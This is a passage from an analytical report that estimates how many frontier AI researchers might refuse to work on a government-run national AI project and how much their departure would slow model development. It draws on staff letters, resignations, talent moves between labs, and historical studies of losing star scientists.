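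Research had made little progress by October 2025, when *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) could cite only one contemporary study of how much ethics affects AI companies' willingness to work with the department. The largest recent survey of AI researchers, with 4,260 usable responses from the summer of 2024, was mainly about the risks and benefits of AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. But 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and opinion inside the frontier companies may be very different.

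A smaller survey is more useful because it compares what people believe with where they apply for jobs. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Its main results cover the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated, two-thirds of them Canadian. On the use of their labour for military purposes, 48% had no concern and 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. One respondent wrote that it "would be an honor to serve my country through my work".

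The students ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations in choosing a job. Many had applied to companies involved in at least one of the survey's five issues, which included military work, that troubled them. Only 55% of this group said that knowing about the involvement made them less likely to apply. If the same proportion held for military work alone, about 17% of all the students (55% of the 30% who objected to it) would be less likely to apply to a company because of it. This is a very rough guide to frontier researchers, who are richer than students looking for a first job and can more easily afford to turn an employer down.

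### Letters

Two disputes over military work produced the main staff letters of early 2026. In February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Staff at its rivals wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to keep the same limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 signers on February 27. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half had given their names. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 signers by March 10.

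Google then negotiated its own classified contract. More than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed anyway. The letter eventually gathered around 1,000 names, less than 1% of the company's well over 100,000 employees. The share was probably higher among the people who build models. In 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter against military contracts, according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*.

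A similar protest worked in 2018, when about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and the company let the contract lapse. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why staff had less power eight years later. Google had closed many internal mailing lists, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had weakened employees' position, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. British DeepMind staff responded by trying to form a union, as *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported in May. A union could organise a strike, which would put more pressure on Google than a letter, and members would give up less than by resigning. Most of them probably could not join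 a classified American project anyway, because they are not US citizens.

The largest letter of the year, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers that day, when it had 1,134 entries, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic had 5,300 employees two months later, so about 10% of its staff had signed. According to Willison, the total later reached 1,324.

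Roughly 100 of the named signers give a research title. The number of researchers must be much higher, because most signers describe themselves only as "Member of Technical Staff" or don't list a job. At least seven mention pretraining in their titles, six of them at OpenAI. The signers also include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, as well as recruiters, account executives and a content producer.

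This letter is weaker evidence about refusals than its number of signatures suggests. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signers asked Washington to "support an international effort" to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. So many of them may want more government involvement, and some might welcome a national project if they thought it would proceed more carefully than the companies. One Anthropic signer, a foreign national, called a US-supported effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world. Signing was also safe, because both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

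Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24%, stayed anonymous. About half the signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged Google and OpenAI to resist the Pentagon, did the same. People apparently thought it riskier to sign when their employer might disagree. A pledge to refuse government work would be riskier still, so it would probably attract fewer names than either letter.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

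Nearly all the staff of a frontier company have threatened to leave only once, and they did so because the board had fired their chief executive. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit the same day in solidarity, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and replaced her within two days.

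Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would run a new AI subsidiary, and promised everyone at OpenAI a job there. On Monday about 500 employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate the two men. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported more than 700 signatures by that afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) counted 747 out of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. The signers included Murati and Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had helped remove Altman and now regretted it.

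The letter's wording allowed the signers to stay. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes them as saying that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft. The board held out at first, but Altman was back as chief executive by the end of the week (Hetzner, 2023). Investors had also been pressing for his return, so the staff were not solely responsible for it. Pachocki, one of the three who had quit, is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

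Most of the signers had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered the sale "as good as dead" without him. Other employers also wanted to hire them. Fortune (2023) reported that the chief executive of the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees on work visas.

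Later accounts suggest that many signatories would not have gone to Microsoft. In an interview repeated in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, a former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, according to Wccftech, and some employees felt pressured to sign. A commenter on the forum post *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* knew several people who had signed without fully supporting the letter, but guessed that such people were a minority. Nobody can say how many of the 747 would have left, because the board backed down before they had to choose.

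The revolt shows that almost the whole staff of a frontier company can unite within three days, and a government planning a takeover should take that seriously. But the conditions were unusually favorable. The staff's leaders supported them, a rich company had promised them jobs, and they stood to lose money if they did nothing. Most of these conditions would be reversed in a takeover. The government might control every frontier company in the country, leaving staff no comparable employer, and people who stayed could keep their salaries and perhaps their stock. A takeover would most resemble the revolt if the companies' chief executives refused to cooperate and asked their staff to follow them.

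### Resignations in 2026

Few people are known to have quit a frontier company over military work in 2026. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over its Pentagon contract. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google, left after the company signed its own contract with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner wrote that he knew of only one other person who had done so, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by August "multiple employees" had publicly given the deal as their reason for resigning, but gives no number.

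Safety concerns have led to resignations too. Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee and later quit, publicly criticizing the company's safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed his criticism but stayed at the company.

| What people did | Number | Share of staff | Cost to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed "Pacing the Frontier" at Anthropic, 2026 | 533 | about 10% | Very low, since the company endorsed it |
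| Signed DeepMind's letter against military contracts, 2024 | about 200 | about 5% | Low |
| Signed Google's letter against classified work, 2026 | about 1,000 | under 1% | Low, with some risk to their careers |
| Threatened to leave OpenAI, 2023 | 747 | 97% | Low, since Microsoft had promised them jobs |
| Publicly resigned over Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | at least 2 | far below 1% | High |

If ten people left Google over the deal, that is one resignation for every 100 signatures on the letter against it. The real number is uncertain because people who disapprove of their employer often leave quietly or for several reasons. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and other senior researchers announced their departures. Fortune (2026) attributes the turmoil at DeepMind to delayed models and earlier exits as well as a "bruising internal fight" over defence work. Dean had signed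 a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but he left to start a company, so counting him as a refusal would be a guess.

### Why so few signers leave

Most of the people who signed a letter in 2026 had not threatened to quit, so the signatures don't show how many would resign. Many could disapprove of Google's contract without working on it, because they went on improving a general model that the Pentagon also used. The students surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues made a similar distinction when they said that their comfort would depend on what their own team did. That distinction would be harder to make in a national project, where everyone would be working for the government, many of them in secret. Resignations over a supply contract therefore probably understate how many people would refuse to join one.

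On the other hand, quitting would be a greater sacrifice under a national project than it is now. Researchers who quit one frontier company usually join another, often with a large bonus. Turner's case is unusual because he turned down approaches from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote about his resignation. If the government took over all the frontier companies, every researcher who refused would have to leave frontier work or the country.

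Each person's choice also depends on what colleagues do. Suppose a company has 100 researchers. Five will leave whatever their colleagues do, ten more will leave if at least five others have gone, and another 20 will leave if at least 15 have. The five resign, the ten follow, then the 20 do, and the company loses 35 people. But if a bonus persuades one of the first five to stay, four departures are too few for anyone else to follow. The company then loses four people instead of 35, although the other 99 researchers hold the same opinions as before.

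Turner had this weakness in mind when he planned his campaign. He thought Google could break up a large group of dissenters by offering the senior ones $15 million each to stay, because nobody in the group would know how committed the others were. He therefore pinned his hopes on Dean alone, who publicly supported Anthropic in court but, as far as Turner could tell, never threatened to resign.

People may also underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts. While 30% of the students were concerned about military use of their work, they guessed that only 17% of people in their field were. A letter with a public count of names can quickly correct this mistake, as the growth of the OpenAI letter from 500 names to 747 suggests. But people who believe leaving is pointless hold back even when they know that others agree with them. Some students argued that the company would simply hire someone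 else, and signers of "Pacing the Frontier" accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone.

### Senior researchers

Refusals would do the most damage if they came mainly from the people who lead training runs. Leading researchers can refuse more easily than their junior colleagues. In *The implicated scientist*, an essay urging AI researchers to reject military funding, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) point out that senior academics have more freedom to act on their principles, while early-career researchers depend on others and foreign students face extra risks. Top researchers at companies also have the protection of savings and many would-be employers.

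Elite researchers also have more reason to stay. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes a small group of them who have great influence over company policy because they are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI instead attributes its change of policy to what it was seeing in its own technology. Either way, a researcher who believes that arguing from inside works has a good reason not to resign.

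This influence has limits. On October 1 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi treats the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate, but a company might fire people for such a breach whatever their opinions. A classified project would have more power over its critics than OpenAI does, because officials could revoke their clearances.

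We can't tell from the resignations whether senior people are more likely to refuse. Of the four people named above who quit over military work or safety in 2026, Kalinowski and Mayrhofer held senior positions, but in hardware and phone security. Three of the most senior people in Google's AI work, Dean, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and all three still worked at Google when Turner published his account. Only about 3% of the first 600 signers of the letter to Pichai were directors or vice-presidents. Nothing here suggests that the leaders of training runs are much more likely to refuse than their colleagues, but the sample is tiny, and a few strong-minded people could change the outcome at a particular company.

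### What an emergency would change

A foreign attack would probably reduce refusals. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), nearly 90% of participants in RAND's survey thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression, and more than 75% of each group considered Russia and China serious threats. CSET also found that a defensive purpose makes many people more willing to take part. Some researchers who would turn down a peacetime project might join one after an attack on an American city or power grid.

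Other emergencies could increase refusals. Turner began his campaign after federal officers killed at least two people in January 2026, and initially wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security. If a government took over AI development during domestic unrest, staff might suspect that it planned to use the models against its own citizens. An accident caused by AI could increase or reduce refusals, since some researchers would want the government to take control while others would refuse to build anything more powerful. A war with China would put researchers with family there in a painful position.

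### A defensible range

The range of 2% to 30% applies to a peacetime takeover in which researchers keep their pay, their workplace and most of their colleagues, and the companies' leaders cooperate. The lower end is based on the resignations at Google. If 200 signers were 5% of DeepMind in 2024, the division had about 4,000 employees, and ten resignations would be 0.25% of them. A takeover would affect everyone's own work, so eight times that rate, or 2%, seems a cautious minimum, though the multiplier is a matter of judgement.

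The upper end comes from the surveys, in which 24% to about a third of respondents disliked some or all defence work. For the rate to reach 30%, almost everyone with such doubts would have to act on them, and very few did in 2026. A figure near 10% is more plausible than either end.

The range would not hold under harsher terms. If researchers had to move to a guarded site, accept constant monitoring and live on a government salary, many would decline for reasons unrelated to ethics. The students ranked pay, professional development, work-life balance and location above ethical concerns, and such a project could do badly on all four. More than half might turn it down, but there is no evidence to support a better estimate. The range would also fail if the companies' leaders led the refusal, as the 97% at OpenAI shows.

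If the five largest American developers each have about 640 researchers, the rough estimate for Anthropic, they have 3,200 in total. A refusal rate of 2% to 30% would then mean 64 to 960 refusals, and 300 refusals would require a rate of about 9%. A few hundred refusals are therefore quite likely if refusals by any of these researchers count. They are much less likely among the 150 to 650 people who are essential to the companies' models, since even 30% of 650 is only 195.

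## What happens when leading researchers leave?

No frontier company is known to have stopped building competitive models because its leading researchers left, although Meta fell well behind after losing most of the team that made its first Llama model. OpenAI and Google both lost people who had led their best-known models, and both later regained the top ranking. At most about a dozen prominent people left in each case, and the companies were growing quickly, so these cases are weak evidence about what hundreds of simultaneous refusals would do. Better-controlled studies of biologists, physicists, chemists and mathematicians found that losing top scientists does lasting damage to their collaborators and departments but does not stop the work.

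### OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six others in 2021. About a dozen OpenAI employees, out of fewer than 200, joined in the first months. The team behind GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, lost a much larger share of its members. Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors went to Anthropic, including Tom Brown, the first author, and Amodei, the last.

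OpenAI still built the strongest model of the next generation after Anthropic's founders left. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was clearly ahead of Anthropic's first Claude model, which came out the same day. Anthropic first led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' blind votes, in March 2024. Even this experienced group needed about three years to overtake OpenAI, though it spent part of that time raising money.

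The departures may have delayed GPT-4. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, though its main training run ended after about 27. OpenAI spent much of this time rebuilding its training software and designing a new supercomputer with Microsoft, which it would probably have done anyway. The departures could have delayed GPT-4 by several months without outsiders being able to tell. They clearly didn't cripple OpenAI. Some of the leavers' most valuable work, on scaling laws, was already published. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers, both stayed.

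Other senior people left OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, resigned in May. John Schulman, a co-founder who led post-training, went to Anthropic in August. On September 25, Mira Murati (chief technology officer), Bob McGrew (chief research officer) and Barret Zoph (a vice-president for post-training) announced that they were leaving. Radford left in December. By then only three of OpenAI's 11 co-founders still worked there.

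OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, two weeks before Murati's announcement, and it presented the much stronger o3 in December. Work on both must have been well under way while most of the people who left were still there. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, disappointed many reviewers, and Google took first place on Chatbot Arena a month later. OpenAI regained it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The departures could have caused this temporary setback, but so could faster progress at Google, or large pretraining runs that improved models less than OpenAI had hoped.

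Some of the people who left came back. Murati founded a startup, Thinking Machines Lab, which then lost much of its founding group. The Next Web (2026) reports that five of them went to Meta, three returned to OpenAI and one joined xAI. Zoph also returned to OpenAI, but Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that he was leaving again by June 2026. People who refuse government work on principle would probably be harder to win back than people who leave for a startup, who may return if it disappoints them.

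In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited a group of researchers from OpenAI within weeks. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026), an automated tally of press reports, counts 12 researchers who moved that year, though it could be off by a few. Seven of the 11 recruits Zuckerberg named in June came from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4 and became chief scientist of Meta's new lab. Others had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

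GPT-5 came out only weeks later, so its success doesn't show how OpenAI coped with the loss. In November Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on many tests, and Altman declared a "code red" to speed up work on ChatGPT. That is about when the loss of a dozen researchers might start to show. But Google's own progress is a simpler explanation, because Gemini 3 would have been a strong competitor whoever worked at OpenAI.

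### Meta's first Llama team

Fourteen people wrote the paper that introduced Llama in February 2023. According to Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, most had left Meta by May 2025. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* names the three who remained: a research scientist, a research engineer and a technical programme leader. Five of the other 11 went to Mistral, a French company that two of them, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-founded. The 11 had worked at Meta for more than five years on average, CryptoRank reports, and left one at a time between January 2023 and early 2025.

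More than half had left by the end of 2023, yet Meta's models kept improving. Llama 3 was a success in April 2024, and the largest version of Llama 3.1, released that July, came close to the best closed models on many tests. Meta's position worsened with Llama 4 in April 2025. A specially tuned version reached second place on Chatbot Arena, but the public version ranked far lower, behind open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A month later Meta divided its AI staff into a product team and a unit for developing Llama.

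It is hard to blame Llama 4's shortcomings on the loss of the original authors, because most of them had left before Llama 3 succeeded. Even if all 14 authors from 2023 had stayed, they would have been a small minority of the more than 500 people credited in the Llama 3 paper. Interconnects' explanation, that Meta had many skilled researchers but no small group able to decide what went into the model, fits the dates better. The departures may still have contributed, because long-serving researchers from the first Llama team would have been obvious candidates for such a group.

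Mistral's first model is better evidence that researchers take know-how with them when they leave. The company started in April 2023 and that September released a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In Mistral's own tests, it beat a version of Meta's Llama 2 almost twice its size. A few experienced people had built a team and a competitive small model in five months, without Meta's code or records. But a small model is much easier to build than a frontier model, and Mistral has rarely competed for first place since.

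### Google DeepMind in 2026

Google lost all three leaders of its Gemini models in about seven weeks. Noam Shazeer led the work with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. He announced his move to OpenAI in mid-June 2026. This was less than two years after a $2.7 billion deal brought him back to Google (Quartz, 2026).

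The same week, John Jumper left for Anthropic, Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Jumper had shared a Nobel prize with Demis Hassabis for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Keenable lists two more DeepMind researchers who went to Anthropic in June, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel.

On August 5, Dean and Vinyals left to found a startup called Discovery Loop with two other well-known Google researchers, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis handed over the running of DeepMind the same day. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was already DeepMind's chief technology officer and had worked with Hassabis for more than 13 years, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌AI一夜巨震，Gemini换帅，首席科学家带三个大牛出走创业* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 4% on the news.

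Google was in difficulty before Dean and Vinyals left. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (肖, 2026) reports that the company had postponed Gemini 4 twice and that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed release dates in June and mid-July. The smaller models Google released in May and July did not match the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model due in June was probably late because of problems in the spring, when Shazeer was still there, so the delays may have encouraged people to leave as well as resulted from their leaving. 肖 traces both the delays and the departures to an older conflict inside Google, where AI researchers supply other divisions with models but also compete with them for resources.

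Google recovered within three months. In October, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), although only selected users had access to the model. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google could evidently finish and release a leading model without the three people who had led the work. But Hassabis had written in August that Gemini 4 was going well, so the most important design decisions were probably made before Dean and Vinyals left. The generation after Gemini 4 will be a better test. Google also stayed on good terms with the founders of Discovery Loop. Alphabet invested in the company and Google Cloud supplies its computing power, so Google may still benefit from their ideas. A government could not expect the same from people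 who had refused to work for it.

### Why the rankings reveal so little

| Departures | People | What they had led or built | Next major models | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020–21 | about 12 | GPT-3, scaling laws | GPT-4 | Ahead in 2020 and again in 2023 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | at least 7 senior people | Research, post-training, early GPT models | o3, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 | First in May 2024, behind Google in March 2025, first in August 2025 |
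| OpenAI to Meta, 2025 | about 12 | Parts of GPT-4 and the reasoning models | GPT-5 and its successors | First in August 2025, behind Google in November |
| Meta, 2023–25 | 11 of 14 authors | The first Llama | Llama 2, 3 and 4 | Leading open models in 2023, behind Chinese ones in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 8 | Gemini, AlphaFold | Gemini 4 | Behind in August, first in October, third in November |

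The companies' growth hides much of what they lost. In the two years after the revolt of November 2023, OpenAI grew to several thousand employees, so it hired far more people than it lost. Computing power grew as well. Suppose a company trains its next model with four times as much computing power as its last, but wastes a fifth of it because experienced people have left. It still has 3.2 times as much useful computing power as before, so outsiders see a much better model and can't tell that the old team would have built an even better one.

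The companies also had time to adjust. Meta lost one of the Llama paper's authors every two or three months on average, which left time to hand over some of the work. At OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki was ready to succeed Sutskever as chief scientist, and Kavukcuoglu was ready to take over at Google. If hundreds of people refused on the same day, many of the natural successors could be among them.

Other features of these cases make departures look more harmful than they were. People sometimes leave a team because it is already struggling, as the dates at Google suggest. Rankings also compare a company with its rivals, and most of those who left joined a rival. When Shazeer moved to OpenAI, Google could fall in the rankings because OpenAI improved, even if Google's own work didn't suffer. If a government controlled every frontier company in the country, researchers who refused would have no domestic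 rival to join, although some might move abroad.

These biases don't cancel out exactly, so the cases can't show whether a dozen departures would delay a company by six months or not at all. But they make it unlikely that losing any particular dozen people would keep a large frontier company from building a competitive model for several years. OpenAI, for example, lost a quarter of GPT-3's authors and led again with its next major model.

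### When a star scientist dies

To measure the effect of losing a scientist, researchers need cases in which the loss had nothing to do with how well the work was going. Sudden deaths come close to this kind of natural experiment. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) began with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 112 had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research.

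They then followed the medical school professors who had written papers with these stars, an average of 47 per star. They paired each collaborator with similar scientists whose own star co-author was still alive. If a collaborator's output fell from ten papers a year to nine while the comparison group's fell from ten to nine and a half, the death would account for half a paper of the annual decline, and age or general trends for the rest. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

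Collaborators' output fell by about 8% relative to the matched scientists' output. It still fell, though by less, when the economists left out papers written with the star, so the loss of a co-author did not explain the whole decline. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output showed no sign of recovering afterwards.

Collaborators' output seems to have fallen mainly because they lost the star's ideas. Those whose research topics were closest to the star's lost 12.2% of their output, but collaborators at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere. The loss was larger when the star had been heavily cited, but no larger when the star had been unusually well funded. If collaborators had mostly depended on the star for money and connections, their output should have fallen more after the death of a well-funded star.

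A second study found that other people can fill the gap. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the deaths of 452 star scientists, some sudden and some after long illnesses, and looked at whole areas of research instead of individual collaborators. It used topic-matching software to identify 3,076 small subfields in which the stars had been active, and compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had lived. After a star died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%.

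Five years after the death, the newcomers' extra papers made up for the collaborators' lost ones. These extra papers were also more likely than usual to be among the most cited. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and had not been the star's direct competitors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had hesitated to challenge such a prominent person. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's collaborators could still restrict access to funding or journals.

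This is reassuring about the loss of a few famous researchers, but it applies poorly to a classified project. A biologist can enter a new subfield by reading its papers and applying for a grant, but outsiders could not read or build on a secret project's results unless the project hired and cleared them. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates a field in a few large teams, as it does in frontier AI.

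Even a full recovery within five years would come too late for a frontier company, because the field moves quickly: OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-5 in just over five years. A national project that took that long to recover would count as crippled.

However, a company that lost its leading researchers could succeed much as the newcomers did. Others would get their first chance to make the main decisions, and some of them might have better ideas. Nobody has tested this at a frontier company.

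### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included the universities. It extended the law to Austria in 1938. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2012) used the dismissals to measure how losing many people at once affects research departments. He compared this with the effect of the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War.

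His data cover 105 departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics at 35 universities, at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. The government dismissed 15.0% of the physicists, 14.1% of the chemists and 18.7% of the mathematicians. Losses varied greatly between departments. Heidelberg lost 60% of its mathematicians and almost 10% of its chemists, but no physicists. According to *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (小野塚, 2012), people often had not known which colleagues had Jewish grandparents, so most of those dismissed had probably been treated like everyone else until the Nazis came to power. This makes it less likely that their departments were already in decline.

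The dismissed scientists were better than average. The physicists among them had published 23.8% of their field's papers in top journals before 1933 and received 64% of the citations. Eleven of the dismissed scientists had won or would later win a Nobel prize.

Waldinger measured the damage in standard deviations, a unit based on how much departments normally differ in output. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, or about one person in an average department, its output fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. The published version, *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), reports almost the same effects.

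He estimates that from 1933 to 1980, affected departments published 33.5% fewer papers in top journals than they would have without the dismissals. That is a loss of 9,576 papers, about eight times as many as the dismissed scientists had published. Losing a scientist in the top 5% did far more harm than an average loss, lowering long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations.

Demoralised colleagues don't seem to explain the damage. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found that scientists who had kept their jobs were no less productive after losing colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. An earlier draft (Waldinger, 2009) also found that scientists who lost co-authors did become less productive. This agrees with the American evidence that sharing ideas with a star scientist matters more than working in the same building.

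The damage lasted so long mainly because departments that had lost excellent scientists appointed weaker ones, who stayed for decades. The departments' smaller size explains only part of the decline. Top scientists probably prefer to work with other top scientists and are better at recognising talent, so a department that loses them can find it hard to recruit their equals.

Many other things harmed German science in these years, including the war, the division of the country and scientists' isolation from foreign colleagues. Comparing departments within Germany and Austria removes the effect of anything that hurt them all equally, and the results hardly changed when Waldinger allowed for differences between the occupation zones. But the estimates also leave out any harm the dismissals did to the whole country's science, for example by making it unattractive to foreigners.

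### From a few departures to hundreds

Hundreds of refusals would resemble the dismissals much more than the death of one scientist, because many people would leave the same organisations at once, with no time to train their successors. The scale is also similar, since the Nazi government dismissed between 14% and 19% of the scientists in each field, near the middle of the 2% to 30% who might refuse a peacetime national project.

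The studies of single deaths can't simply be scaled up to this size. Suppose ten of a company's 100 essential researchers leave, and losing one would reduce each remaining person's output by 8%. If the other nine departures do no further harm, the 90 who remain do the work of about 83. If each of the nine instead cuts what is left by another 8%, they do the work of only about 39. A study in which each collaborator loses one star can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

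The German data include departments that lost several people, and they are evidence against the worst case. The scientists who stayed worked about as well as before, and the affected departments still published roughly two-thirds of the papers they otherwise would have. But an average decline in individual output could understate the delay at a frontier company, because a missing pretraining expert can hold up everyone else, while a university department that loses an optics specialist can continue its other work.

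In other ways a national project would be better off than a German university. The dismissed professors took most of their unpublished knowledge with them, but a frontier company's code and records would stay behind. The dismissals also removed a disproportionate number of the most cited physicists and mathematicians. Refusals might remove fewer of the best people, because leading AI researchers may be no more likely to refuse than their colleagues.

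The finding that losing staff did four times as much harm as losing the same share of buildings is the part of this research that applies least to AI, and it should not serve as an estimate for a national project. A physicist in the 1930s could do theoretical work almost anywhere, but nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of expensive chips. Computing power therefore matters much more to AI research than laboratories did to physics, and a government that seized the companies would keep all of it even if researchers left.

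A national AI project that lost its best-known researchers would probably also have trouble hiring. According to Axios, leading researchers are valuable partly because they can recruit other sought-after scientists, and one major departure can prompt others. The project would have to persuade strong candidates to join without them, and officials who know little about AI might have to choose among the applicants. Strict citizenship rules would further shrink the pool of candidates, as racial and political exclusion did in Germany.

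Poor hiring would affect a project later than the refusals themselves would, because in its first year the project could finish models that others had designed, as Google did with Gemini 4.

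## How could a project replace the researchers it lacks?

A national project could build a new team to replace researchers who refused, or give more of their work to AI systems. Since 2023, new teams have built models close to the best in 9 to 17 months, but most of these teams had leaders hired from frontier companies. AI systems already write most of the code at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by October 2026 they had roughly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. They are still weakest at the kind of judgement that makes leading researchers hard to replace.

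### Four new teams

Three of the best-known recent entrants built models near the frontier. Amazon had more money than most, but it had not clearly done so by September 2026.

| Team | Started | First model near the frontier | Time taken | Experienced hires | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 17 months | Many, from the start | Very large |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 17 months | Few | Modest |
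| Meta's Superintelligence Lab | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months | Many | Very large |
| Amazon's AGI team | Mid-2023 | None clearly | Over three years | Several | Very large |

Elon Musk founded xAI with 11 other people, most of whom had worked at Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. Igor Babuschkin had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jimmy Ba had co-invented Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. xAI announced its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. In the company's own tests, Grok-1 beat the model behind the original ChatGPT but was well short of GPT-4. Grok-2, released nine months later, was close to the best models, and Grok 3 took first place on Chatbot Arena in February 2025.

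The founders' experience probably explains the fast start, because they knew how to write training software and which published designs to trust. Computing power explains more of the last step. In 2024 xAI filled a building in Memphis with 100,000 GPUs in about four months, and it said Grok 3 used around ten times as much computing power as Grok-2.

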